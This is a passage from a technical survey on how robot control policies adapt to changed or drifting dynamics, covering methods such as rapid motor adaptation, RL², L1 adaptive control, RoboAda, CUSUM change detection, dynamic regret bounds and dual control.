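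Using data from 20 policies is meant to prevent a form of model exploitation. When Dai and colleagues trained the network on data from a single good policy, it predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed at once. The prediction was wrong because the training data contained nothing like the second policy's motion. In a simulated test that kept the number of recorded steps the same, fine-tuning reached a normalized return of 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50 policies and 0.90 with 320.

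The generated runs also have to be short, because the network's errors build up. On the slippery floor in simulation, policies fine-tuned on runs of 100 steps succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 12.6% for policies fine-tuned on runs of 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning also penalizes the policy wherever several copies of the network's output layer disagree about the next state. This is the same pessimism used in offline reinforcement learning, and a moderate penalty worked best. Removing the penalty cut success on the slippery floor to 77.6%, and multiplying it by ten cut success to 60.4%, because the policy then barely changed.

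The robot needs a separate half-hour of data for each new condition, and it has to collect that data while running a policy that makes it fall over. Dai and colleagues leave safer data collection to future work. The method suits a robot that will carry the same heavy load for months, but it can't help one that steps onto an oily patch and has a fraction of a second to respond.

### Teachers and students

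Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) designed rapid motor adaptation (RMA) to let a walking robot adapt within a fraction of a second. They argued that a robot on unfamiliar rocky ground might damage itself before it had collected even a few minutes of walking data, so it should learn in simulation how to adapt as well as how to walk.

Training takes place in a simulator, where the true parameters are known. A *teacher* policy receives the robot's state and 17 numbers: the size and position of the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the ground. An encoder network compresses the 17 numbers into eight, and reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the eight numbers retain the information that matters for walking. A real robot has no access to the 17 numbers, so Kumar and colleagues trained a *student* network to predict the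 encoder's eight numbers from the last half-second of states and actions. This is possible because the joints never move exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load, the motors and the ground.

Two details make the method practical. The student trains on runs in which its own guesses, random at first, control the robot, so its training data includes much more stumbling than it would if the teacher did all the walking. The student also doesn't have to recover the true parameters. A heavy load and weak motors may affect a leg in the same way, and the student doesn't need to distinguish them if the right response is the same.

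In 2021, Kumar and colleagues compared the following policies in simulation, over slightly wider parameter ranges than in training. For instance, the load went up to 7 kg instead of 6, and the friction coefficient up to 6.0 instead of 4.5.

| Policy | What it knows about the dynamics | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The true parameters | 76.2% |
| RMA | Eight numbers inferred from half a second of motion | 73.5% |
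| Domain randomization | Nothing | 62.4% |
| Explicit identification | Estimates of the 17 original numbers | 56.5% |

Inferring the dynamics instead of being given them lowered the success rate by 2.7 percentage points, and ignoring them lowered it by 13.8. Estimating the physical parameters themselves worked less well than ignoring them, which supports the decision to infer only what matters for walking. A real 12 kg robot running RMA crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs and often carried a 12 kg load, twice the heaviest in training. With the adaptation module switched off, the robot seldom fell under loads above 8 kg, but it did not move forward either.

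In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022) used the same approach with a history of only 15 observations, about 0.3 seconds. Their small four-legged robot reached 3.9 metres per second.

RMA has done less well in later tests. In Dai and colleagues' simulated test with the 15 kg load, an RMA policy trained on loads of up to 20 kg completed 70% of the walking segments, while their policy tuned to that load completed 97%. On the slippery floor, the RMA policy completed 95% and theirs 99%. The RMA policy also followed the commanded speed less accurately and used more power. Its training range covered both conditions, so the width of that range probably explains the worse results. RMA has no guarantee of working outside the training range, because the student has only learned to recognize variations that the simulator produced.

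A student also never learns to look for information. A teacher that already knows how slippery the floor is gains nothing from the test step with the slip sensor, so it doesn't take that step, and neither does a student that copies it. This matters little in walking, where every step reveals something about the ground, but it would matter a lot for a robot that had to lift a box slightly to find out what it weighed.

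### Recurrent policies trained across many environments

An agent can learn to seek information if training rewards it for the whole process of finding out and then using what it found. This is the idea of Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*. Their training loop is short:

1. Draw an environment at random and start a recurrent network with a blank memory.
2. Let the network act in that environment for several episodes, keeping its memory from one episode to the next.
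3. Add up the reward over all those episodes, and use ordinary reinforcement learning to change the weights so that the total rises.
4. Blank the memory, draw another environment and repeat.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the weights change slowly and store what the environments have in common, while the memory changes at every step and stores what is specific to the current environment. An early action that earns no reward can still raise the total reward if it helps later, so this kind of training can teach a robot to take a test step.

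In 2016, Duan and colleagues tested how close this comes to optimal play on gambling machines with several arms, each paying out with an unknown probability. A rule called the Gittins index is Bayes-optimal when future rewards are discounted over an endless run, and a program can compute it approximately. With five arms and ten pulls, the network averaged 6.7 wins and the Gittins rule 6.6. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network averaged 439 wins, compared with 464 for the rule and 250 for random play. To find out why the network fell behind, they trained an identical network to imitate the Gittins rule, and it matched the rule's score. The network's memory was therefore good enough, and the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning used to train it.

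The pattern was the same in small random environments with ten states and five actions. The network beat every hand-designed algorithm with ten episodes but lost to several with 100. Its advantage with little experience makes sense because it can learn from training when to stop exploring and use a decent policy, whereas most of the hand-designed algorithms are designed to do well in the long run.

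A recurrent network of this kind stores its belief in its memory in an unreadable form. Other methods train a network to output the belief explicitly. *VariBASed* (2026), which combines such a network with planning, describes both approaches as using a lot of computation in training so that the network can approximate Bayesian inference with little computation when used.

The training environments act as the policy's starting belief about the dynamics. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. If a robot applied the rule exactly and its starting belief covered only dry and icy floors, it would treat slips on an oily floor as evidence of ice and become more certain of ice with each slip. A trained network may generalize better or worse than this, and nothing in its training determines which.

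### Correcting the commands of a finished policy

Engineers can keep a policy unchanged and make the altered robot behave like the original, instead of preparing the policy for every variation. For example, if a motor lost half its strength, doubling every command between the policy and the motor would restore the commands' original effect.

Adaptive control offers a way to build such a layer without knowing the fault in advance. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, added one to several finished policies. Every few milliseconds, the controller does the following:

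1. It predicts the robot's motion from a nominal model and compares the prediction with the measurement.
2. It treats the whole difference as a disturbance, whether the cause is a heavier load, a weak motor or a push.
3. It smooths out the fastest changes in the estimated disturbance and subtracts the rest from the policy's command.

The controller requires no training on altered robots and needs only one measurement interval to form an estimate. In 2021 simulations, it let a policy keep balancing a pole on a cart with six times the original mass. On a real two-jointed pendulum with its motor gain cut by half, a policy trained in the nominal simulator failed alone but succeeded with the controller. When Cheng and colleagues also added 450 g to the second link, that policy failed even with the controller. A policy trained with domain randomization also failed alone under these conditions but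 succeeded with the controller, so combining the two methods can work where each fails by itself.

The controller can cancel only disturbances that act through the same channels as the motors. A drone's propellers can directly offset the weight of a heavier package, since the added weight acts along the line of thrust. They cannot push sideways against a crosswind without first tilting the drone, and in the simulations the controller reduced the effect of wind but did not remove it. The controller also needs a nominal model in the form of equations, which is hard to get for a robot arm that handles arbitrary objects.

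Gradient updates do not need the equations. The robot uses a network to predict the motion each command will produce. After each stretch of movement, a program compares the predictions with the recorded motion and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The controller then searches for commands that the updated network predicts will produce the desired motion. Ordinary training takes many such steps, so GrBAL (Anusha Nagabandi and colleagues, 2019) trains the starting weights in advance to make a single step on a few recent measurements useful. In principle, the network can adapt to any change that shows in the motion, but the updates also respond to errors caused by noise. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much damage this can do and proposes a remedy.

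### RoboAda

RoboAda, published in November 2026, adapts large pretrained policies for robot arms. These policies take camera images and a written instruction, and output a *chunk* of planned movements, such as the next 16 steps. The camera cannot show that a box is full of iron or that a joint has worn. Zhang and colleagues argue that in such cases the plan is usually still right and only the commands are wrong. RoboAda therefore does not change the plan or the policy's weights, and instead estimates how the arm turns commands into motion.

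Zhang and colleagues trained an *inverse model* on the original robot. It takes a stretch of measured motion and returns the command that the original robot would have needed to produce it. If an arm receives a command of 1 and moves only half as far as it should, the inverse model returns 0.5. Each step thus pairs the command sent (x) with the inverse model's output, which serves as the label (ν), without any reward signal or human help.

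**Hypotheses.** For each direction of movement, RoboAda keeps three explanations of these pairs:

- Unchanged: ν = x.
- Scaled and shifted: ν = ax + b, which covers weak motors and constant offsets.
- State-dependent: ν = ax plus an offset that varies with the arm's situation, such as a load that appears only when the gripper closes on an object.

It estimates a and the offsets from the pairs by a form of least squares in which old pairs gradually lose influence.

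**Weighting.** Before RoboAda uses a new label for fitting, each hypothesis predicts it, and the hypotheses that gave it a higher probability gain weight. Testing on unseen labels keeps flexible hypotheses from gaining weight merely because they can fit noise. The calculation is the same as the one about ice and slips, except for two precautions. RoboAda counts the evidence at a quarter of its strength, and the accumulated total shrinks by 40% with every chunk. Suppose the scaled hypothesis makes each of 16 labels 1.65 times as likely as the unchanged one does. At full strength, this evidence would favour the scaled hypothesis by about 3,000 to 1, but after one chunk the ratio is only 7.4 to 1.

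**Corrected commands.** RoboAda then sends the command with the smallest expected squared error, averaged over the hypotheses. If the planned movement is p, and hypothesis m has weight w, scale a and offset b, the command is

x = Σ w·a·(p − b) / Σ w·a²,

where the sums run over the hypotheses. (The full formula has extra terms for uncertainty about a and b, which usually make the correction smaller.) If RoboAda is certain that the arm has half its strength, the command is 0.5p / 0.25 = 2p. If it gives equal weight to half strength and no change, the command is 0.75p / 0.625 = 1.2p, which is well short of the halfway point of 1.5p. A doubtful RoboAda thus leans towards leaving the command as it was.

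Zhang and colleagues tested RoboAda on five pretrained policies in 40 simulated table-top tasks, under eleven physical shifts that included weaker responses to commands, a softer controller, delayed commands, constant offsets, extra loads and weak joints. With RoboAda, average success rose from 27.8% to 62.9%. The gain differed between policies. Cosmos Policy's success rate rose from 25.1% to 73.2%, and Fast-WAM's rose from 23.5% to 51.9%. On a simulated two-armed robot whose joint targets were off by a few degrees, success rose from 24.9% to 78.8%.

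RoboAda needs little experience. When the arm carried out only 30%, 50% or 70% of each command, its estimate of the scale *a* reached the true value within four to six chunks. For shifts that a scale, an offset and a delay can describe, Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that knew the true values from the start. That version succeeded 82.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for RoboAda and 29.2% for the policy alone, so having to estimate the values lowered the success rate by only five percentage points.

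The comparison with seven other ways of adapting used Cosmos Policy and seven of the shifts.

| Method | How it adapts | Success with a shift | Success with no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The policy runs as trained | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| TTT layer | Gradient step on a linear layer | 30.2% | 47.5% |
| AdaJEPA | Gradient steps on a network's last layer | 39.8% | 93.8% |
| Sandwich-Residuals | Gradient step on small input and output corrections | 42.5% | 87.5% |
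| RMA-style | Network infers the dynamics from recent motion | 44.8% | 90.0% |
| JEPA-TTT | Gradient steps on all labels so far | 45.5% | 86.3% |
| ALRA | Gradient steps on a scale and an offset | 46.8% | 95.0% |
| GrBAL | One gradient step from prepared weights | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | Weighted hypotheses | 69.6% | 95.0% |

The last column shows that six of the seven rival methods made an unchanged robot worse, in one case halving its success. GrBAL was the best of them on altered robots, where it added 19.3 points, but it subtracted 13.7 points on unchanged ones. By these figures, using GrBAL would help on average only if the robot was altered more than about 42% of the time. Most robots are in good order most of the time, so for them GrBAL would do more harm than good.

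These figures may not reflect how well the seven competing methods perform in their original settings, because Zhang and colleagues re-implemented all of them and none was designed for policies that output chunks. Each competing method did receive the same labels and the same handling of delays, so the comparison of update rules is fair. GrBAL outperformed RoboAda, with a success rate of 62.5% against 55.0%, when the test included both doubled joint friction and an error in gravity compensation.

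To test what the weighting contributes, Zhang and colleagues ran the scaled hypothesis alone, with no option of concluding that nothing had changed. Under the eleven physical shifts, it succeeded 75.6% of the time, the same as the full method. Under random noise in the commands, which averages out to zero, it succeeded 50.9% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the policy with no adaptation and 62.8% for RoboAda. The state-dependent hypothesis alone fell to 31.2%. The large gains on altered robots therefore come from the labels and the fitting, while the weighting keeps the method from adapting to noise. Even with the weighting, some policies lost up to about four points when there was no shift.

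RoboAda adapts to the robot it is controlling, so a change need not resemble anything in the policy's training. Zhang and colleagues still used invented robots, with scales between 0.25 and 1.6 and various offsets, delays and loads, to tune how quickly it learns. Physical limits also restrict it, since an arm at 30% strength would need commands more than three times as large and the controller caps commands at a maximum. When objects weighed 100 times as much as in training, RoboAda raised Cosmos Policy's success rate from 58.0% to 76.5%. At 200 times, it raised the rate only from 36.8% to 45.0%. All these tests were in simulation, and the method lacks the stability guarantees that control engineers look for.

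RoboAda's main limitation is that it assumes the plan is still right. It can make a weak arm follow the intended path, but it cannot choose another path when the new dynamics require one. On the icy floor, for example, no rescaling of the fast gait's commands would produce the ice gait.

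## Dynamics that keep changing

RoboAda gradually reduces the weight of old evidence. That would waste data if the arm never changed again, because every reading of a constant quantity improves the estimate. If the readings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 readings has a typical error of 0.01. But if the quantity rises by 0.01 at every step, the average of all the readings lags behind by half of the total rise, so the error grows with more data and reaches 50 after 10,000 steps.

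A belief can go wrong in the same way. For example, a robot might get a reading at every step from the earlier slip sensor, where each reading changes the odds by a factor of four. On a dry floor, one reading in five indicates a slip, so after 1,000 steps the robot has had about 600 more readings without a slip than with one, and it puts the odds of a dry floor at about 4⁶⁰⁰ to 1. If the floor then freezes, the robot needs about another 1,000 steps to get back to even odds. The robot applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it wrongly assumes that the floor never changes.

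### Four kinds of change

The right remedy depends on how the dynamics change. The STORI benchmark includes sudden, gradual and recurring changes, but an agent can also cause changes itself.

| Kind of change | Example | Value of old data | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch | A spring snaps | Misleading from that moment | Detect the switch and start again |
| Slow drift | A bearing wears | Falls a little at every step | Give recent data more weight |
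| Recurring condition | A joint stiffens every cold morning | High again when the condition returns | Store models and policies |
| Caused by the agent | A fast gait wears out the bearing | Depends on how the agent behaved | Include the cause in the state |

### How long a memory should be

For slow drift, the simplest remedy is a *sliding window*, which averages only the last w readings. Suppose that each reading has noise with variance s² and that the true value moves by d per step in a constant direction. Averaging w independent readings reduces the variance to s²/w. The readings are on average about w/2 steps old, so the estimate lags by about dw/2. The expected squared error is therefore about

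E(w) = s²/w + (dw/2)².

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives −s²/w² + d²w/2 = 0, so the best window is

w = (2s²/d²)^(1/3).

For s = 1, this is about 27 steps at d = 0.01 and 126 steps at d = 0.001. The typical error (the square root of E) is then 0.24 and 0.11. Ten times slower drift only roughly halves the error, because the smallest achievable error is proportional to the cube root of d.

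A designer seldom knows d, but choosing the wrong window length increases the error only moderately. A window half the best length raises the typical error by about 19%, and one twice the best length raises it by about 29%, so guessing too short is safer than guessing too long.

*Discounting* has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off. It multiplies the weight of every old reading by a factor λ at each step, so the agent can update a running average without storing the readings. For d = 0.01, the best λ is about 0.926, which gives the same error as the best window at this level of approximation.

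Neither method suits a quantity that stays constant for a long time and then jumps. Between jumps, a longer window is always better, but just after a jump, most of the readings in a long window are out of date.

### Detecting a change

For abrupt changes, an agent can keep all its data until it detects a change and then discard them. A standard detection method is *CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum". After each observation, the algorithm adds to a running sum the logarithm of

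(probability of the observation after a change) / (probability of the observation without one).

It resets the sum to zero whenever the sum becomes negative and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. Because of the resets, evidence from a thousand dry steps can no longer accumulate and make the robot overconfident.

With the slip sensor, each slip adds log 4 to the sum and each reading without a slip subtracts log 4. The table gives exact averages for three thresholds, in units of log 4, starting from a sum of zero.

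| Threshold | Steps to an alarm after the floor freezes | Steps to a false alarm on a dry floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 30 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 560 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 9,090 |

Raising the threshold by one unit adds about 1.7 steps to the delay and makes false alarms about four times rarer. A high threshold is a good choice if the agent would have to relearn everything after a false alarm, unless a few steps of delay could be disastrous. Small changes take much longer to detect. If ice raised the probability of a slip only from 0.2 to 0.3, the evidence would accumulate about thirty times more slowly.

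CUSUM requires a model of the dynamics after the change. Colombo's 2020–21 master's thesis, *Game-theoretic policy optimization for non-stationary environments characterized by abrupt changes and drifts*, compares the current model with every stored model and with a hypothetical new one. The hypothetical model's predictions are the current model's, shifted by the smallest change worth detecting.

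Detecting changes works poorly on its own when dynamics drift, because drift has no single moment of change. Colombo therefore keeps two models of each condition, one trained on all the data from that condition to recognize it and one trained only on the latest data to improve the policy. In one test on the Half-Cheetah, the back leg's motors gradually lost all their strength over 20,000 steps. The performance of MBCD, an earlier detection algorithm, worsened as the leg failed, while Colombo's algorithm adapted. A third method that also favoured recent data adapted too, so the emphasis on recent data probably made the difference.

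### Keeping policies for conditions that return

A robot whose joint stiffens every cold morning shouldn't have to relearn how to walk each time. In 2006, da Silva and colleagues gave their agent a separate predictor and policy for each condition. When none of the predictors was accurate enough, the agent created a new pair and trained it from scratch on new data. Separate policies prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones, but the agent must train another pair for every new condition. Colombo reduces this training by starting each new policy as a copy of the current one.

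In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) describe an agent with one model and one policy that trains only on new data after a change. They argue that old experience can contradict the new conditions. For example, a car that has lost grip might take corners too fast for longer if it still trained on data from before the change. If an earlier condition returns, the agent may have to relearn it, so they recommend other methods when engineers know in advance which changes to expect.

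### Robots that retrain themselves

Domberg and Schildbach's agent uses DreamerV3, which learns a model of the dynamics and trains its policy mostly on runs generated by that model. During deployment, the model predicts the next 15 steps, and a program later compares these predictions with what happened. If the prediction error for either observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, training restarts and continues until the reward, the prediction errors and several internal training measures have settled.

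| Robot | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker, ten runs | The gear ratio of one random joint halves | Walks again within 10,000 steps (two minutes), with slightly less reward |
| Simulated four-legged ANYmal, nine runs | Three motors in one hind leg slow to a third of their speed | Walks steadily after about 5,000 steps (four minutes) |
| Real model car, one-tenth scale | The policy moves from the simulator to the car | Drives steadily after about 10,000 steps (eight minutes) and matches its simulated reward after about 40,000 |
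| The same car | Socks on the rear wheels reduce grip and cut the reward by about 20% | Learns within about 10,000 steps to drive slightly slower and avoid slipping |

The socks hardly affected the average prediction error, because averaging over all the sensors hid a sharp rise in the error for the car's turning speed. Monitoring the reward as well therefore helped. Domberg and Schildbach also show a failed run with the ANYmal, in which the measures never settled and the adaptation was abandoned.

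The experiments have no control runs with retraining switched off, so they don't show exactly how much of each recovery came from learning. Some damaged walkers could walk almost normally from the start. The car is more convincing because it was crashing before it retrained, but there was only one car. The detection rule may also have trouble with slow drift, because the recent average would drift too and the rule might never raise an alarm. The agent also has to make a mistake, usually several times, before it learns to avoid it, which Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge would rule the method out for many real uses.

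### Dynamic regret and variation budgets

Ordinary regret compares an agent with the best single policy for the whole run, which is a weak standard if the dynamics change. The earlier robot scores 1 per step with the right gait for the floor, 0 with the wrong one and 0.6 with the shuffle. If the floor is dry for 500 steps and icy for 500, the best single gait is the shuffle, which earns 600 points. A robot that always shuffles therefore has zero regret, although switching gaits when the floor changed would have earned 1,000.

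*Dynamic regret* compares the agent with the best policy for each moment:

dynamic regret = Σ (ρ*_t − r_t),

where r_t is the agent's expected reward at step t, and ρ*_t is the best average reward per step that any policy could earn if the dynamics and rewards of step t lasted forever. The shuffling robot has a dynamic regret of 400. A robot that sees its score and changes gait whenever it scores zero has a dynamic regret of at most 2, one point for a wrong first guess and one for the switch.

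No agent can keep dynamic regret low if the world changes arbitrarily at every step, so theorists limit the total amount of change. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use two *variation budgets*, one for rewards and one for transitions:

B_r = Σ max |r_{t+1}(s, a) − r_t(s, a)|,

B_p = Σ max ‖p_{t+1}(· | s, a) − p_t(· | s, a)‖₁.

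Each sum is over time, each maximum is over all states and actions, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities. If the probability of falling with a given gait rises from 0.001 to 0.05, B_p increases by 0.098, whether the floor freezes at once or over an hour.

Cheung and colleagues assume that the changes do not depend on the agent's policy. Without this assumption, an agent with lower dynamic regret can earn less reward. Suppose a robot's fast gait earns 1 per step but ruins a bearing after 1,000 steps, after which every gait earns 0.2, while its slow gait earns 0.8 and does no damage. Over 10,000 steps, a robot using the fast gait earns 2,800 and one using the slow gait earns 8,000. Yet the fast robot has no dynamic regret, because it always used the best gait for the bearing's current condition, while the slow robot has a dynamic regret of 2,000. If the state included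 the bearing's wear, an agent that planned ahead would favour the slow gait.

### What algorithms can guarantee

In an environment that doesn't change, the regret of a good learning algorithm grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, where a round may be a step or a whole episode. Suppose T rounds are divided into L stretches of equal length, and the environment changes only between stretches. An agent that restarted its learning at the start of each stretch would have a regret of about √(T/L) per stretch, or √(LT) in total.

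A fixed window does worse. With a window of w rounds, the agent may choose badly for about w rounds after each change, and noise costs it about 1/√w per round the rest of the time. The total, Lw + T/√w, is smallest when w is about (T/L)^(2/3), and it is then about L^(1/3)T^(2/3). For a million rounds with ten stretches, this is about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for perfectly timed restarts. (These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

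Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, achieve a dynamic regret of about

min { √(LT), Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T }

in many settings without knowing L or the total amount of change, Δ. Even an algorithm that knew both could not achieve a better rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The first expression is useful for a few abrupt changes. It says nothing about continuous drift, where every round counts as a new stretch and √(LT) equals T. The second covers drift. If the world moves by d in every round, then Δ = dT and the bound is roughly d^(1/3)T, so the average loss per round never falls to zero. It depends on the cube root of the drift, just like the smallest error in the memory-length calculation.

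Wei and Luo's algorithm has to detect improvements as well as failures. If a robot detours around a locked door, its reward won't drop when somebody unlocks the door. The algorithm therefore starts fresh copies of the learner at random times, for trials of various lengths. In a block of 1,024 rounds, it typically schedules about 32 one-round trials, 8 of 16 rounds and 2 of 256 rounds, among others. Short trials can reveal large changes quickly, and longer ones can reveal smaller changes. The whole algorithm restarts if the rewards fall well below the learner's predictions, or if a fresh copy earns much more than the earlier predictions allowed.

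The guarantee is weaker for tasks that are not divided into episodes. Wei and Luo's bound then has an extra term of T^(3/4) unless the algorithm knows either L and Δ or the *diameter*. The diameter is the average time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. Cheung and colleagues' earlier bound for such tasks is proportional to (B_r + B_p)^(1/4)T^(3/4), whether or not the budgets are known.

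Cheung and colleagues also found that a plain sliding window can fail in these tasks even when its length is well chosen. Suppose a robot is in a room with two doors, exactly one of which is open at any time. If it tries the left door while the right one is open, and later tries the right door while the left one is open, there will seem to be no way out based on the data in its window. They avoid this problem by enlarging the set of models that the agent considers possible and letting the agent act on the most favourable one.

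*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) uses a simpler method, restarting Q-learning at regular intervals, with the number of restarts proportional to Δ^(2/3)T^(1/3). Under constant drift, the interval is proportional to d^(−2/3), the same power as in the formula for the best window. A second version adapts to an unknown Δ. These results mostly concern tables of states or linear models. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (2023) extends the theory to much broader classes of models. Its algorithm must be given the amount by which the dynamics vary within each window. The paper sketches a way to remove this requirement but leaves the proof to future work.

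### The cost of updating a plan

Even an agent that knows exactly what has changed has to work out how to respond, and a change to one action can alter the best choice in almost every other state. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) considered problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where each change only moves probability between two possible next states of a single action. They proved that, in the worst case, keeping even a rough estimate of the best achievable value up to date takes time almost proportional to S × A × H per change, which is little better than solving the problem again from scratch.

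However, the proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are to solve. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted SETH in October 2026. The theorem holds only "unless SETH is false", so it no longer rules out fast updates.

A similar limit may still exist. Papadimitriou and Peng's proof turns a search for overlapping sets into a sequence of changes to the dynamics. Chen and Williams (2018), in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors*, show that a closely related search is hard if it is hard to find two lists of zeros and ones that never have a 1 in the same position. Chukhin notes that the hardness of this second problem is still a conjecture, although *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) has removed one argument for it when the lists are long.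 Papadimitriou and Peng start from a more demanding version of the overlap problem, so basing their theorem on this conjecture would require a new proof.

Their positive result, which doesn't depend on SETH, covers the case where the only changes are new actions. An algorithm can then keep an approximate value up to date in time that depends on H and the required accuracy, but barely on the number of states. A new action can never lower the best achievable value, so the algorithm has to raise each stored value only a limited number of times. A robot that gains a new gripper may therefore need far less computation to update its plan than one whose joint has worn.

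### Planning against bounded drift

All these methods respond to changes that have already happened. An agent can also prepare for future changes if it knows how fast the dynamics can change. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes an agent that knows the present dynamics and a limit on their rate of change, but not the direction. The agent searches through sequences of actions and assumes the worst change that the limit allows. This is robust planning with an uncertainty set that starts as a single point and grows with every step into the future.

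Suppose a robot can cross a frozen pond by a route with 20 steps on the ice or a longer route with only 5. The probability of breaking through the ice is currently zero but can rise by up to 0.001 per step, so at the k-th step it is at most 0.001k.

| How the robot plans | Risk on 5 steps of ice | Risk on 20 steps of ice |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that the present dynamics last | 0% | 0% |
| Assumes the worst permitted drift | 1.5% | 19% |
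| Assumes a risk of 0.02 at every step | 10% | 33% |

The last row shows ordinary robust planning with a fixed uncertainty set large enough to cover the worst step of the long route. It greatly overstates the danger of the short route, because the ice cannot deteriorate that much in five steps.

In practice, the agent has to estimate the present dynamics, so the uncertainty set should start out as large as the error in that estimate, which a well-chosen window keeps small. Because the agent can measure again and replan after every step, its caution matters most for decisions it cannot easily reverse, such as walking out to the middle of the pond. The method does not protect the agent if the ice suddenly cracks, because an abrupt change exceeds the limit on the rate of drift. Raising the limit enough to allow for cracks would make even the next step look dangerous.

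## When caution and adaptation conflict

A robot at the edge of a frozen pond can't both stay on the bank and step out to test the ice. Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 in his theory of dual control, in which a good action both probes an uncertain system and handles it cautiously. Annaswamy and Fradkov call the right mix of the two the grand goal of adaptive control. A designer could avoid the conflict by showing that either probing or caution is unnecessary, and there is an argument for dropping each.

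### Two arguments for needing only one

The argument that an adaptive agent needs no robustness goes as follows:

1. The dynamics last long enough for the agent to use what it learns.
2. The agent's data can tell the possible dynamics apart.
3. The learner can represent the true dynamics.
4. Mistakes made while learning cost little.
5. Therefore, the agent will soon act almost as well as if it had known the dynamics all along, and guarding against other possibilities would only waste reward.

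The argument that a robust agent needs no adaptation is shorter:

1. The true dynamics lie in the uncertainty set.
2. One fixed policy does well enough on all the dynamics in the set.
3. Therefore, that policy will do well enough on the true dynamics, and learning more about them isn't worth the trouble.

Each conclusion follows if its premises are true. For a robot that carries similar loads over similar floors, all the premises may hold, in which case the choice hardly matters. On the dry or icy floor, the second argument fails because no fixed policy can guarantee more than 60% of the possible score. The first argument may succeed there, depending on the details.

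### When trying a gait pays

On that floor, a robot that tries a gait and switches if the gait scores 0 loses at most one point, so it scores at least n − 1 over n steps. The shuffle scores 0.6n, so trying is better in the worst case when n is at least 3. The table shows how this changes when mistakes lose more points or the floor changes.

| Floor | Worst-case score from trying and switching | Trying beats shuffling |
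|---|---|---|
| Never changes | n − 1 | From 3 steps on |
| Never changes, but one wrong gait costs 20 extra points | n − 21 | From 53 steps on |
| Never changes, but a wrong gait ends the run | 0 | Never |
| Alternates every k steps | About (k − 1)/k per step | From k = 3 on |

Each step with the right gait gains 0.4 points over the shuffle, so a mistake that loses c points in total takes c/0.4 steps to recover. With the extra 20 points, c is 21 and the robot needs more than 52.5 steps. These figures are for the worst case. A robot that is 95% sure the floor is dry expects to lose only 0.05 × 21 = 1.05 points by trying the fast gait, so trying it is better on average if the robot has at least 3 steps to take. Whether the robot plans for the worst case or the average can therefore matter more than how many points a mistake loses.

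If the floor alternates every k steps, the robot loses one point after each change. At k = 2 it averages 0.5, and at k = 1 it always scores 0, because it always chooses the gait that was right one step earlier. A robot that knew the schedule could change gait in time and lose almost nothing at any k, so fast change makes adaptation fail only if the agent can't predict it.

Whether testing is worthwhile also depends on how reliable the evidence is. If the robot can't see its score and has to use a step to check the slip sensor described earlier, which is right 80% of the time, a single test is worthwhile when the robot has at least 5 steps. With a sensor that is right 65% of the time, it needs at least 14 steps, and at 60% or below, the test is never worthwhile.

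### When history is worthless

Now suppose an opponent chooses the floor at every step. The opponent knows the robot's policy but not the result of any coin toss the robot uses. Whatever has happened so far, the robot chooses its next gait with some probability for each of the three, and no set of probabilities guarantees an expected score above 0.6 on both floors. The opponent can therefore keep the robot's expected score to at most 0.6 at every step. The shuffle already scores that much, so memory can't improve the worst case.

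History becomes less useful as the floor changes more often. If the floor can change at most L times, a robot that switches whenever it scores 0 loses at most L + 1 points. Over 100 steps, this robot beats the shuffle in the worst case if L is at most 38.

Robust planning often builds in this kind of opponent, because a rectangular set usually lets nature choose again at each step. This makes history worthless to the planner, even if the real floor never changes. The set also treats the two gaits as independent, so it includes a floor on which both fail. A robot that tried both there and then shuffled would score 0.6(n − 2), less than if it had shuffled from the start. On the real floor, one gait's failure implies that the other will work, but the rectangular set leaves out this connection. A planner that uses such a set will therefore find no worst-case benefit in learning, however informative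 the real floor is.

Learning becomes worthwhile again when the opponent has less freedom. In *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* (Rantzer, 2020), the opponent can choose a new disturbance at every step but must keep the dynamics it chose at the start. In one example, the system behaves like a cart on a frictionless rail whose motor may be wired backwards. No fixed linear controller can stabilize both versions, because a rule that pushes the cart back to the centre with one wiring pushes it away with the other. Rantzer's controller tracks how well each possible wiring fits the cart's motion so far and acts on the one that fits better. It guarantees a limit on how much it amplifies disturbances, even while it is learning.

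The guarantee depends on the wiring staying the same. In a simulation, Rantzer reversed the wiring after ten steps. The controller recovered, but it took longer than it had at the start because the old data still favoured the old wiring.

### Policy portfolios

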